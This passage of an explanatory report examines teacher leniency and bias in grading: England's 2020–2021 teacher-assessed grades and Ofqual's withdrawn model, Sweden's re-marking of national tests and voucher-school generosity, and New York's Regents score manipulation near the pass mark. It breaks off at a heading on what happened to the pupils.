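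Lee and Newton found that a slight bias towards girls was common, while the results for ethnic minorities suggested bias both for and against them. The most consistent finding was that teachers rated pupils with special educational needs lower than others with the same test results, which held in nearly every analysis that included them. Some of this difference could come from teachers coaching these pupils more intensively for the test, which would raise their test scores above their usual standard. In English, a fair teacher's rating could also differ from the test result because only the teacher assessed speaking and listening.

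### Grades without exams in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the government announced that the summer's exams would not take place. Schools instead had to submit the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the pupils within each grade. Two teachers of the subject signed off the grades, and the head declared them accurate. Schools could check their grades against past results, but there was no time to train teachers across the country to apply a common standard.

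Schools submitted much higher grades than usual. According to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020), 37.7% of the A-level grades they submitted were an A or A*, the two highest grades, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Ofqual had planned to correct for leniency with a statistical model. As it explained in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, so the model kept each school's ranking and replaced its grades.

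For each subject in each school, the calculation was roughly:

expected share at a grade or above = the school's past share + the change expected from this year's pupils' earlier results

Suppose that 25% of a school's history pupils had achieved an A or better in previous years, and that this year's pupils had done well enough in their exams at 16 to raise the model's prediction by five percentage points, to 30%. In a class of 20, the top six pupils in the teacher's ranking would get at least an A, even if the teacher had recommended ten. The seventh would get a B at best, and better work would have helped her only if it had led the school to rank her higher.

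The model could not make reliable predictions for very small classes, so pupils kept their teacher's grades if fewer than five took the subject. For groups of five to 15, Ofqual combined the teacher's grades with the model's. Pupils in small classes therefore benefited more from any leniency in their teachers' grading.

Standardisation would have brought the share of A and A* grades down to 27.6%, close to the 2019 level. It left 59% of A-level entries unchanged, lowered 39% and raised about 2%. Most reductions were by a single grade, but Noden, Rutherford and colleagues calculated in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that about one pupil in ten lost three or more grades in total across their subjects.

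Pupils received these standardised results on 13 August. Four days later, after a public outcry, Ofqual told the exam boards to award the higher of the school's grade and the model's. The final share of A and A* grades was 38.1%, slightly higher than in the schools' own grades, because a few pupils kept a model grade that was better than their school's.

Ofqual had tested the model on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, its predictions were within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of pupils. That may be accurate enough for estimating national results, but a one-grade error can lose a pupil a university place. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), from the Office for Statistics Regulation, criticised the limited checking of individual results before their release. It also found that a key cause of the anger was a widespread belief that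 the model had disadvantaged poorer pupils, although Ofqual's analyses showed that the gaps between groups had not widened.

Noden and colleagues likewise found no link between family background and a loss of three or more grades, after allowing for schools and subjects. At a typical school, the predicted risk of such a loss was 15.7% for a white girl and 14.5% for a white boy. But the model could do little to correct any bias in a school's ranking. If a teacher had ranked boys too low in the class, standardising the grades would have left the pupils in the same order.

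### A second year of teachers' grades

In 2021 the government abandoned the model and relied on teachers again. Teachers now graded what pupils had shown they could do in the topics they had been taught, rather than predicting exam results. They used whatever evidence they thought suitable, and exam boards checked some of it. The share of A and A* grades rose again, to 44.3%, as Whieldon (2021) reported in *A-level results 2021*. Three A* grades went to 6.9% of pupils, up from 1.9% in 2019.

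| Year | How pupils got their A-level grades | A or A* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020 | Standardised grades, withdrawn after four days | 27.6% |
| 2020 | School's grade or standardised grade, whichever was higher | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teacher assessment | 44.3% |

From 2019 to 2021, girls' results improved by about a fifth of a grade relative to boys'. Pupils with special educational needs, who had done slightly better than similar pupils in 2019, did slightly worse in 2021. Both changes match the pattern in Lee and Newton's review, although two years of disrupted schooling may also have affected these groups differently.

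### Which pupils gained from teachers' grades

Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, compared the grades that schools submitted in 2020 with exam results from the two previous years. The schools' grades averaged about half a grade higher. The standard deviation of the A-level grades that Noden and colleagues tabulated was about 1.3 grades, so half a grade is nearly 0.4 SD, about four times the typical bias against boys in Lavy's Israeli study. A rise of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile of the earlier grade distribution to about the 65th.

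The extra generosity was spread fairly evenly. Apart from pupils' earlier results, all the pupil and school characteristics that Stratton and colleagues studied together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades. But a group bias as large as the one in Israel could easily fit within Ofqual's figure. If half the pupils are boys and half are girls, a difference of 0.2 SD between them explains only 1% of the variation, and a difference of 0.1 SD explains 0.25%.

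The comparison between years is more informative, and it also showed little change. The clearest difference at A-level was that boys' small lead over girls shrank, which could reflect a slight bias towards girls or the continuation of an earlier trend. Teachers told Ofqual that boys more often make a "last minute push" before exams, which they found hard to include in their predictions. This gives some support to late revision as an explanation for Lavy's results in Israel.

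*Stereotyping and ethnicity gaps in teacher assigned grades* (Burn, Fumagalli and Rabe, 2024), a University of Essex study, compared teachers' 2020 grades with earlier exam results, separately for English and maths, at GCSE, the qualification pupils take at 16. MiSoC's summary of the research, *How do teacher-assessed grades differ from exam grades for ethnic minority students?*, reports that ethnic minority pupils gained between 0.1 and 0.2 of a grade in maths relative to White British pupils, and lost about 0.07 of a grade in English. Opposite shifts like these partly cancel out when researchers combine subjects, which may be one reason Ofqual saw so little change.

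Burn and colleagues found that trends since 2017 accounted for only a small part of the changes, and only for some groups. The results did not depend on whether pupils were already close to the top grade. When the researchers allowed for differences in pupils' characteristics between years, the gain in maths shrank but the loss in English roughly doubled. They consider stereotyping a convincing explanation, although the MiSoC summary is more cautious because nobody observed what the teachers believed. The loss in English agrees with what Gibbons and Chevalier found at age 14. In both subjects, the shifts were much smaller than the general rise in GCSE grades, which was about three fifths of a grade.

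Another way to look for bias is to compare pupils on either side of a grade boundary. A teacher who ranks pupils within each grade, as English teachers did in 2020, must decide who comes last among the As and who comes first among the Bs. These two pupils should be almost equally good, so without bias, no group should be more common just above the boundary than just below it. Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues, in *Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement*, found that girls were more common just above it. One version of their paper also reports a bias in favour of white pupils, and another reports a bias in favour of pupils from richer families. The result for girls therefore looks firmer than the other two.

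### How much of the rise was leniency?

Nobody can calculate the grading gap for 2020 or 2021, because no pupil had both a teacher's grade and an exam grade. The rise in top grades is measured across different pupils in different years, and it has several possible causes besides favouritism.

Teachers' predictions left out many of the things that go wrong in exams. Ofqual had asked for the most likely grade, but almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Even predicting the most likely grade can inflate results. If ten pupils each have an 80% chance of a B and a 20% chance of a C, a teacher who predicts the most likely grade for each will predict ten Bs, while an exam would produce about eight Bs and two Cs. The predictions would raise the class average by a fifth of a grade, even though the teacher was fair to each pupil.

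But if pupils were just as likely to do unexpectedly well, predicting the most likely grade for each would only remove some of the highest and lowest results, without raising the average. The example works because its pupils can do worse than expected but not better, which is true of real pupils mainly at the very top, among those heading for an A*. So bad days explain part of the rise only because teachers ignored them while still counting good days, which is a form of leniency even if no teacher meant to favour anyone.

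In 2021, pupils also had several chances to show what they knew, on topics they had studied. Ofqual thought teachers might have given them "some benefit of the doubt". A pupil who does well in one of three assessments has shown that she can do the work, and a teacher may reasonably give her credit, whereas an exam would have tested her only once. Some of the second rise could therefore reflect a different definition of good performance.

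Results from normal exam years are not a neutral baseline either, because exam boards use statistics when setting grade boundaries to keep standards similar from year to year. The share of A and A* grades was 26.2% in both 2017 and 2018 and 25.2% in 2019. Thousands of schools working separately had no such control over the national total. The total could also have drifted if outsiders had marked the work without knowing pupils' names but had no common rule for turning marks into grades.

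Exams returned in 2022, and Ofqual chose to lower grades in two stages, aiming first for about midway between the 2019 and 2021 levels. About 36% of A-level entries in England received an A or A* that summer, and about 27% did in 2023. The fall does not show how lenient teachers had been, because Ofqual had decided roughly how far grades should drop before any pupil sat an exam.

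## Sweden: teachers mark national tests while schools compete for pupils

In Sweden, teachers' grades decide who gets into popular schools and university courses every year, as they did in England during the pandemic. Pupils also take national tests, which are meant to give teachers a common standard, but their own teachers usually mark these too. Grades and test results can differ widely. *To trust or not to trust* (Gustafsson and Erickson, 2013) reports that 19% of pupils failed the maths test at the end of compulsory school in 2011, but only 5% got a failing grade in maths.

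Swedish schools also compete for pupils. Since 1992, public money has followed each pupil to the school she chooses, whether a municipality or a private owner runs it. By 2012, about a quarter of upper secondary pupils (roughly ages 16 to 19) attended privately run schools, most of which belonged to companies allowed to pay out profits. Tyrefors Hinnerich and Vlachos (2016), in *The impact of upper-secondary voucher school attendance on student achievement*, call the privately run schools voucher schools, although municipal schools also receive money per pupil. A generous mark can help a pupil get into university and help her school attract more pupils.

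### The inspectorate's re-marking

The government suspected that teachers marked their own pupils' tests too leniently, and in 2009 it told the Schools Inspectorate (Skolinspektionen) to re-mark a sample. Earlier Swedish studies had mostly found a small tendency towards leniency. The National Agency for Education (Skolverket), which is responsible for the tests, had concluded in 2008 that marking all of them centrally would cost too much. Re-marking a sample was cheaper, at no more than 20 million kronor a year.

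For the first round, 633 schools sent in copies of about 29,000 tests that teachers had already marked. A private company recruited 211 teachers, who marked the copies again at home. The second round covered about 35,000 tests from 750 schools, and its results were almost identical. When the two marks differed, the original teacher's mark was usually higher, especially at the top of the scale.

For the tests that pupils take at about 16, Gustafsson and Erickson took the percentage on which the teacher's mark was higher and subtracted the percentage on which it was lower. The figures below are averages of this difference over schools.

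| Part of the test | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| English reading and listening | 2 | 3 |
| English essay | 13 | 12 |
| Swedish reading | 20 | 24 |
| Swedish essay | 21 | 24 |

The English reading and listening questions have short or multiple-choice answers, while the Swedish reading test asks pupils for their own reflections on a text. As in Finland, the gap was largest where markers had the most discretion.

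Some re-markers told the inspectorate that they read the marking instructions more strictly than when they marked their own pupils' tests, because they had no relationship with the pupil. The inspectorate took this as a sign that teachers are less objective about pupils they know, and recommended hiding pupils' identities from markers. It admitted that it could not tell which of the two marks was correct. But according to Gustafsson and Erickson, it gave the media the message that teachers were too lenient, and the reports damaged public trust in teachers.

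### Gustafsson and Erickson's critique

Gustafsson and Erickson, education researchers at the University of Gothenburg, accept that the teachers' marks were higher but deny that this proves bias, because the re-marking differed from the original marking in several ways besides being done by people who didn't know the pupils.

The re-markers were volunteers for a temporary job, and the inspectorate's reports give no information about how they compared with other teachers. Strict markers may have been more likely to apply. The re-markers also worked from copies of handwritten scripts, some barely legible. A teacher who has read a pupil's handwriting for years can make out sentences that a stranger cannot, and may give a higher mark for that reason alone.

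The scales also differed, with teachers marking the tests on a ten-point scale and the re-markers using only four grades. Markers agree less when they have fewer grades to choose from. In a separate study of English essays, the correlation between markers was 0.86 to 0.93 on the full scale and would have been 0.78 to 0.82 with four grades. Gustafsson and Erickson say the change may also have affected leniency, but they don't say in which direction.

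They also interpret the re-markers' remark the opposite way. If teachers become stricter when they mark for an inspectorate, the re-marks may be too low, and the teachers' marks could be about right. The remark suggests that the same person applies different standards to pupils she knows and pupils she doesn't, but it doesn't show which standard is right.

If all teachers were equally lenient, pupils would still be ranked correctly, so differences in leniency between schools matter more than the average. The inspectorate reported large differences between schools, but it could not tell from its design whether they came from the schools or from the re-markers. One re-marker could mark up to ten tests from the same school, so a strict re-marker could make an ordinary school look lenient. The inspectorate had about 70 English tests from each of 34 schools. It could have separated strict re-markers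 from lenient schools by giving every re-marker one or two tests per school and having several people mark some of the same tests.

It also drew a different sample of schools for each subject, so nobody could check whether a school that was lenient in English was also lenient in maths. Gustafsson and Erickson could compare only parts of the same test. Schools that marked the English essay leniently were only slightly more likely to be lenient on the reading and listening part (a correlation of about 0.25). In Swedish, the correlation between the two parts was 0.37 in the first round and 0.58 in the second. Some of the apparent leniency was therefore probably chance, and would partly cancel out over a whole test. This chance variation would matter even less for a final grade, which also reflects other work over several years.

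When the two marks were far apart, a third person marked the test. This marker was also an outsider, so if teachers' leniency had caused most of these large disagreements, the third marker should usually have agreed with the re-marker. In the first round, third markers agreed with the re-marker on 43% of English essays and with the teacher on 40%. For Swedish essays the figures were 19% and 20%. In the second round, however, they agreed with the re-marker on 42% of Swedish essays and with the teacher on 30%. Gustafsson and Erickson suspect that the third markers had worked out which scripts were in dispute, but that doesn't explain why they favoured the re-marker.

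Gustafsson and Erickson go too far in concluding that the inspectorate's results are "both uninformative and untrustworthy". The re-marking showed that two teachers often give the same essay different grades, which other studies confirm. It also showed that teachers gave higher marks on average than the outsiders, in both years and in every part of the tests in the table. It could not show how much of the gap was favouritism, or which schools were lenient.

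### What later rounds added

The inspectorate kept re-marking tests, and later rounds help answer two of the objections. Skolinspektionen's *Ombedömning av nationella prov 2018* (2019) describes the tenth round, in which teachers re-marked 27,772 test parts from 393 schools. The new mark differed from the school's in 57% of cases. The school's mark was higher in 38% of all cases and lower in 19%.

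By then many pupils typed their answers. Schools had marked 40% of typed Swedish tests more generously than the re-markers did, compared with 45% of handwritten ones, so bad handwriting probably explains only a small part of the gap. The inspectorate also compared both marks on the same A to F scale, so the old mismatch between a ten-point and a four-point scale cannot explain the gap.

The objection that re-marking makes people strict still stands. The inspectorate now calls the re-marks a second opinion rather than an answer key, and accepts that re-markers may be stricter in that role. In the previous round it had two re-markers mark some of the same Swedish tests, and they often disagreed with each other as much as with the teacher. But these tests may have been unusually hard to judge, because the inspectorate had chosen ones on which the first re-marker and the teacher were at least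 two grades apart.

Schools also told the inspectorate how they had marked each test. Someone other than the pupil's usual teacher, mostly a colleague at the same school, marked about a third of the tests. Teachers discussed the marking or marked together for about seven in ten tests, and marked about two in ten without seeing the pupil's name. The table shows how the results varied with these arrangements.

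| How the school marked the test | School more generous | Same grade | School stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's own teacher, alone, name visible | 42% | 43% | 15% |
| Name hidden only | 43% | 35% | 21% |
| Another teacher only | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Joint marking only | 39% | 43% | 17% |
| Another teacher and joint marking | 34% | 46% | 21% |
| All three | 30% | 46% | 25% |

Hiding the name or changing the teacher made little difference on its own. Combining measures lowered schools' marks but barely increased agreement, because a rise in overly strict marks offset much of the fall in overly generous ones. The schools also chose their own procedures, so those that took more trouble may have been stricter anyway. The government has nevertheless required schools to hide names on essays in the higher years since autumn 2018.

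Schools and re-markers agreed much more often on the science tests for 16-year-olds after the tests got new questions and new marking instructions in 2017. The share of tests on which they agreed rose from 29% to 53% in a year, and the share that schools marked more generously fell from 47% to 29%. The schools in the sample changed from year to year, and since 2014 the inspectorate has chosen them from its inspection schedule instead of at random, but a change in the sample is unlikely to explain such a large jump. Results for English and Swedish, which had no such redesign, hardly changed.

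The tenth round also found very little difference between girls and boys. Schools marked 39% of girls' tests and 37% of boys' tests more generously than the re-markers did, a gap that the inspectorate thinks could be due to chance.

### Voucher schools and municipal schools

Tyrefors Hinnerich and Vlachos used the inspectorate's data to test whether voucher schools mark more generously than municipal schools. Their sample covered 48,073 tests from three early rounds, taken by 27,422 upper secondary pupils in maths, Swedish and English. Each test had a mark from the school and one from a re-marker, who saw neither the pupil's name nor the teacher's notes.

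When outsiders marked the tests, voucher pupils scored about 0.06 SD lower than similar pupils at municipal schools. When the schools marked the tests themselves, voucher pupils scored about 0.08 SD higher. Voucher schools therefore marked the same tests about 0.14 SD more generously than municipal schools, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Anyone who compared similar pupils by their schools' own marks would have concluded that voucher schools taught better.

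Most of Gustafsson and Erickson's critique doesn't apply to this result because it compares the grading gaps at two types of school, as Lavy compared the gaps for boys and girls in Israel. If re-markers are stricter with pupils they don't know, the gap grows equally at both types of school, and the difference is still 0.14 SD. The effects of poor copies and a coarse scale also cancel out, as long as they are equal for both types. Tyrefors Hinnerich and Vlachos also adjusted for each re-marker's severity, in case the strictest had received more tests from voucher schools. Random disagreement about essays largely averages out over so many tests.

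This method measures only how lenient voucher schools were compared with municipal schools. Municipal schools may have been lenient too, and the method cannot measure by how much. A hidden difference between the two types of school could also distort the result, for instance if voucher schools sent in worse copies.

The finding that voucher pupils learned less is weaker than the finding on leniency, because it depends on comparing pupils who would have done equally well elsewhere. The researchers had to adjust for earlier grades, family background and much else to make that comparison. Before they adjusted for earlier grades, voucher pupils were 0.22 SD behind others in the same municipality. The 0.06 SD gap that remained after adjustment could be misleading if voucher pupils were also less motivated in ways that weren't recorded. The estimate of leniency is much less exposed to this problem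 because it compares two marks for the same piece of work.

The shortfall was concentrated among weaker pupils, and was about 0.17 SD for those on vocational courses whose parents were not highly educated. The strongest pupils did about as well at either type of school. Voucher schools' leniency was more even, although it was greater on academic courses (about 0.15 SD) than on vocational ones (about 0.08 SD). Pupils on academic courses are the most likely to compete for university places.

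Voucher schools marked more generously than their neighbours, but the evidence does not show that competition was the cause. Voucher schools that were not companies were just as generous as those that were, which suggests that the profit motive does not explain the gap. The gap also remained after Tyrefors Hinnerich and Vlachos allowed for the lower share of trained teachers at voucher schools. If competition pushed every school in an area to raise its marks, leniency might increase with the share of local pupils at voucher schools. They found no clear link between the two, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

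Edmark and Persson (2022), in *Academic results and grading standards in independent upper secondary schools*, also found that voucher pupils got higher final grades than expected from their national test results. These pupils did better on the Swedish and English tests too, but not in maths, where teachers have less freedom in marking. Unlike Tyrefors Hinnerich and Vlachos, Edmark and Persson found the strongest signs of generosity in company-run schools and in those with few trained teachers. But the two studies measured different things. Edmark and Persson compared final grades with tests that the schools had mostly marked themselves, so generous test marking would have hidden part of any generosity in the grades.

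Tyrefors Hinnerich and Vlachos warn against applying their results to compulsory schools, which may differ. In the inspectorate's tenth round, which included younger pupils, voucher schools gave higher marks than the re-marker on 40% of tests and municipal schools did so on 35%. Tommie Rappe Petersson's doctoral thesis, summarised in Uppsala University's *Grades are not comparable across schools* (2026), found that pupils at for-profit compulsory schools had higher final grades than their backgrounds would predict. Better teaching could also produce that result, so it is weaker evidence of leniency than a comparison of two marks for the same test.

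### Marks near a grade boundary

A teacher can also be lenient towards particular pupils. In 2016 the economists Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson published *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests*, a study of Swedish maths tests taken at the end of compulsory school. They could look for leniency without an outside marker, because the number of pupils should change smoothly from one score to the next if teachers mark every test on its merits. They found too many pupils just above the grade boundaries and too few just below, the same sign of cut-off manipulation that other economists found in New York's school exams.

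The teachers tended to help pupils who had a bad day and scored lower on the test than their earlier work suggested. They did not choose pupils by sex or immigrant background. The higher mark may have described these pupils' ability better than the correct one, but it was unfair to pupils who had an equally bad day and whose teachers followed the rules.

Diamond and Persson then estimated how a raised mark affected pupils later. Teachers had raised the marks of pupils they thought were better, so comparing those pupils directly with the rest would have been misleading. They therefore looked at all pupils whose scores were close enough to a boundary for a teacher to have intervened, and used pupils further away to predict how this group would have done without help. Suppose that 1,000 pupils are near the boundary and teachers raise the marks of 100. If 700 of the 1,000 were predicted to finish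 upper secondary school without help and 710 did, the raised marks account for ten extra graduates, an increase of ten percentage points for the 100 pupils who got help.

Pupils whose marks were raised got better grades in later courses, were more likely to finish upper secondary school and start university, and earned more at 23. The girls were less likely to have a child as teenagers. The extra points didn't teach pupils any maths, so Diamond and Persson think the better grade encouraged them, and perhaps their teachers, to make more effort afterwards. Raising everyone's marks wouldn't necessarily do the same good, because some of the gain may have come at the expense of others. A pupil who gets into a popular school on a raised mark takes a place from someone else.

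### The 2026 reform

On 9 June 2026 the Swedish parliament voted to introduce national final exams, which outsiders will mark centrally. According to the Riksdag's *Ett likvärdigt betygssystem* (2026), the reform is meant to make grades reflect pupils' knowledge more fairly and to counter grade inflation. A new scale from 1 to 10 will have no fixed pass mark, which removes the boundary with the heaviest consequences for weak pupils. Teachers could still round a pupil up at any of the nine steps between grades.

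Teachers will continue to set grades, but a pupil's merit rating, which schools and universities use for admission, will combine those grades with her exam results. The exams are supposed to act as a check on the grades, and how well they do so depends on a formula that the government has yet to develop. If grades and exam results counted equally, a school that raised all its grades would keep half the advantage. The government could remove nearly all of it by first adjusting each school's grades to match its pupils' exam results.

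Skolverket's *Digitala nationella prov i svenska och engelska*, a presentation of an earlier plan for central marking, shows how the work might be organised. Qualified teachers would do it as a paid second job, after compulsory training, in online teams of about ten. A lead marker would check that markers kept to the common standard and would re-mark tests where necessary. The agency expected to need 15 to 20% of the relevant teachers each year. The plan would meet several of Gustafsson and Erickson's objections, since the markers would be a larger share of the profession and would all use the same scale.

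The agency was due to start centrally marking upper secondary essays in autumn 2026, according to Regeringskansliet, the Swedish government offices, but that plan has slipped. The digital tests kept failing, and the government stopped them in December 2025, according to *Digital national exams halted by Sweden government* (2025) from AACRAO, an American association of university registrars. Schools have gone back to paper for now.

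The agency had opposed the reform's timetable before the vote. In Skolverket's *Yttrande över betänkandet Ett likvärdigt betygssystem*, its response to the inquiry behind the reform, it warned that a badly prepared change could have serious consequences for individual pupils. It has since told the government that it can introduce the exams only in stages from 2031, according to AACRAO's summary of a Swedish Radio report. The government still plans to hold the first exams in 2029 and to use the new merit ratings in summer 2031. In July 2026 it ordered the agency to develop the exams and to explain in detail by 1 December how central marking will work (Regeringskansliet, 2026).

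## New York: exam scores just below the pass mark

New York City has already made the kind of change that Sweden is planning. Until 2012, teachers marked the state's school-leaving exams, the Regents exams, in the pupils' own schools. The state banned the re-scoring of exams just below the pass mark in 2011, and by 2013 all the city's high schools were using central marking sites staffed by teachers from other schools. Because the two changes came at different times, researchers could measure what happened after each. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1.6 million exams that about 515,000 of the city's pupils took between 2004 and 2010, and followed the scores through the reforms.

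### Two pass marks and a second look

Pupils took exams in five core subjects (English, maths, science, US history and global history), each scored from 0 to 100. Those who entered high school before autumn 2005 needed at least 55 in every subject to graduate, and at least 65 in each for a more prestigious diploma. The state then phased out the lower standard, so most pupils who started in autumn 2008 or later needed 65 in all five.

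The exams combined multiple-choice questions with essays and other open questions. Teachers at the school marked them and used a chart to convert the points into a final score. If a maths or science script scored between 60 and 64, different teachers had to score its open questions again. Principals could order the same for scores of 50 to 54. The aim was accuracy, but nobody had to re-score a script that had just passed. Re-scoring could correct a score wrongly below the pass mark of 65, but scores wrongly above it stood, so even perfectly honest re-scoring would have raised the pass rate.

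The practice became known as "scrubbing" and spread to most other subjects, according to International Business Times' *New York Ends Practice of Scrubbing Regents*. *Rules and Discretion in the Evaluation of Students and Schools* (2011), an early draft of the research by Dee, Jacob and colleagues, gives the statewide results for US history in June 2009. Only 395 pupils scored 64, but 6,412 scored 65. Neighbouring scores higher up the scale were about equally common, with 3,957 pupils scoring 76 and 3,987 scoring 77.

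### How to count the raised scores

Dee and colleagues could estimate how many scores teachers had raised, though not which ones. They first set aside the scores that teachers might have changed. In maths and science, these run from 50 to 55 and from 60 to 65. In English and history, the ranges extend a few points higher because an extra point on an essay usually added four points to the final score, for example raising a 63 to a 67.

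They then fitted a smooth curve (a sixth-degree polynomial) to the number of pupils at each of the remaining scores. Across the gaps, the curve estimates how many pupils would have got each score if teachers had ignored the pass marks. Suppose that 1,000 pupils take an exam with a single pass mark of 65:

| Score | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils expected from the curve | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
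| Actual pupils | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 43 |

The curve predicts 60 pupils just below the pass mark, but there are only 34, so 26 are missing. At 65 there are 28 too many. The two numbers measure the same thing with some random error, so the estimate is their average:

raised scores = (missing scores below the cut-off + extra scores at the cut-off) / 2 = (26 + 28) / 2 = 27

Teachers therefore raised 27 of the 60 scores that would have fallen just below the pass mark, which is 45% of those scores and 2.7% of all 1,000 tests.

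Dee and colleagues give good reasons to doubt other explanations for the spike at the pass mark. Pupils could hardly aim for exactly 65, because only the markers had the conversion chart. Pupils who retake an exam until they pass could also create a spike, so the researchers counted only first attempts. The city's tests for younger pupils also had cut-offs with serious consequences, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no dip or spike.

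Honest correction of mistakes doesn't explain the pattern either. In English, one more essay point usually turned a 60 into a 64, which was still a fail. If teachers had been correcting errors, they would have raised some 60s to 64s and partly filled the gap at 64. But that gap was, if anything, slightly larger than the gaps at the scores just below it. Teachers seem to have added the point mainly when it was enough for a pass.

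The method cannot detect general leniency. If teachers had given every script three extra points, the whole curve would have shifted without leaving a dip or a spike. Some evidence suggests that teachers were lenient more widely. State experts re-marked a random sample of exams from June 2005 and lowered 80% of the scores, though, as in Sweden, the re-markers may have been unusually strict. The method also needs thousands of scores around one cut-off, so it would be of little use for checking safety thresholds at an AI company that tests only a handful of models.

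### Which scores teachers raised

Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cut-off, which amounted to nearly 6% of all tests. The rates were somewhat lower in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions counted for more. In a June 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions, about twice as many pupils scored 65 as 64. In an advanced maths exam with open questions that month, the ratio was about 40 to one. Removing the marker's discretion apparently reduced manipulation but did not end it, although this comparison covers only two exams.

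The rate was 24% at the school on the 10th percentile and 56% at the school on the 90th, and no sizeable group of schools had a rate near zero. Schools' size, poverty and ethnic mix explained almost none of this variation, but their teachers explained more. A school's rates in different subjects were usually only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 or less. The exception was the two history exams, which the same teachers probably marked, with a correlation of 0.78.

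Evidence from staff turnover supports the same conclusion. Dee and colleagues compared each subject's rate at a school in 2004–2006 with its rate in 2007–2009. If all the teachers had stayed, a rate ten percentage points higher in the first period went with a rate about nine points higher in the second. If all of them had left, the earlier rate barely predicted the later one.

Teachers showed little group bias when pupils had just missed a cut-off. They raised the scores of 44.0% of these girls and 43.7% of these boys. They did so for 46.7% of the white and Asian pupils and 43.2% of the Black and Hispanic pupils, a difference partly due to the groups attending different schools. Across all tests, however, teachers raised 6.6% of Black and Hispanic pupils' scores and only 3.6% of white and Asian pupils' scores, because Black and Hispanic pupils were more likely to score near a cut-off. Teachers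 also used what they knew about individual pupils, and within the same school they were less likely to help a pupil who had often been absent or in trouble.

### Ending re-scoring and moving the marking

In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the scores, made with the researchers' help. In May the Board of Regents, which governs education in the state, ordered schools to stop re-scoring near misses, and the instructions for the June exams banned the practice in every subject. In October the board barred teachers from marking their own pupils' state exams, starting in 2013. The city piloted central marking in June 2012. Of the 330 high schools in the study, 164 took part, and the rest continued to mark their own pupils' exams.

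The table shows the share of scores just below 65 that markers raised.

| June exams | Re-scoring | Who marked | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Allowed | Pupils' own schools | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Banned | Pupils' own schools | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Banned | Other schools' teachers (pilot) or own schools (rest) | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Banned | Other schools' teachers | 0.6% | 1.4% |

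Manipulation fell by almost 80% when the state banned re-scoring. The ban applied to every school at once, so there was no comparison group. It also came only months after the newspaper story, so some of the fall may have come from teachers realising that outsiders could detect what they were doing. But the ban did stop teachers from going back to scripts they knew were a few points short.

The evidence for moving the marking is stronger. In 2012 the pilot schools and the others had the same exams, ban and publicity, and differed mainly in who marked the exams. Manipulation disappeared in the pilot schools and hardly changed in the others. The city did not choose the pilot schools at random, but their pupils had similar earlier results, and officials told the researchers that they had not targeted particular schools.

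Nobody tested central marking while re-scoring was still allowed, so central marking might have worked less well on its own. In Israel, outside marking did not prevent leniency near the pass mark. New York's outside markers may have done better because they could not return to an exam once they knew its total score.

Another remedy, suggested by Dee and colleagues in their 2011 draft, was to let schools keep marking but not tell them how points would convert into final scores. A teacher might still want to help a pupil but would not know who needed one more point. English exam boards get a similar effect by setting grade boundaries after the marking. The New York State Education Department's *Regents Act To Ensure The Integrity Of New York’s Testing System* (2011) describes a plan to scan pupils' answers, store them anonymously and send them to markers by computer.

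The state had checked schools' marking for years without stopping the practice. According to the New York State Comptroller (2011), the education department's reviews had found inflated scores, but the department had not made sure that schools corrected the problem. After a critical audit in 2009, it began screening for schools with unusual numbers of scores on either side of 65. The screening compared each school with the state norm, which is a poor way to find score inflation when nearly every school does it. In a review of physics exams from January 2010, the department selected 53 schools and found one whose marking was outside the acceptable range.

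Saunders (2011) reported in *State takes steps to improve test integrity* that even after the newspaper story, a group of department staff found no evidence of widespread cheating. Many teachers might have agreed, since the state had told them to look again at exams that scored just below the pass mark.

### Why teachers raised the scores

The obvious suspicion is that teachers were protecting their schools or their pay. The federal No Child Left Behind law set targets for schools from 2002–2003, and the city later began grading schools from A to F. Both systems relied heavily on Regents results. The city also ran a randomised experiment in which schools that met their targets received up to $3,000 per staff member. If these pressures had caused the manipulation, it should have been more common where they were stronger. Dee and colleagues found almost no sign of this:

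| Comparison | Near misses raised under more pressure | Near misses raised under less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After and before the two accountability systems | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| Schools that missed and met federal targets | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Schools graded D or F and schools graded A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Schools with and without the staff bonus | 41.3% | 44.2% |

These comparisons show that extra pressure did not increase manipulation. They don't show that teachers would have marked strictly without any pressure, because every high school has some reason to want good results. The 2011 draft comes closer to testing that by looking at schools where some advanced pupils take Regents exams at 13 or 14. These schools don't teach older pupils, and their official ratings did not depend on these exams, but their scores also jumped at the cut-offs.

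Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) quotes Dee calling the motive "altruistic". The researchers reached this explanation largely by ruling out others, and they had no information about the individual markers. The explanation has more direct support from the decline in manipulation at 55 as the state phased out the diploma that required that score. Teachers therefore seem to have responded to what a score meant for the pupil. They also raised 37% of near misses on optional exams that counted towards a more advanced diploma, so they were not concerned only with basic graduation.

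### What happened to the pupils

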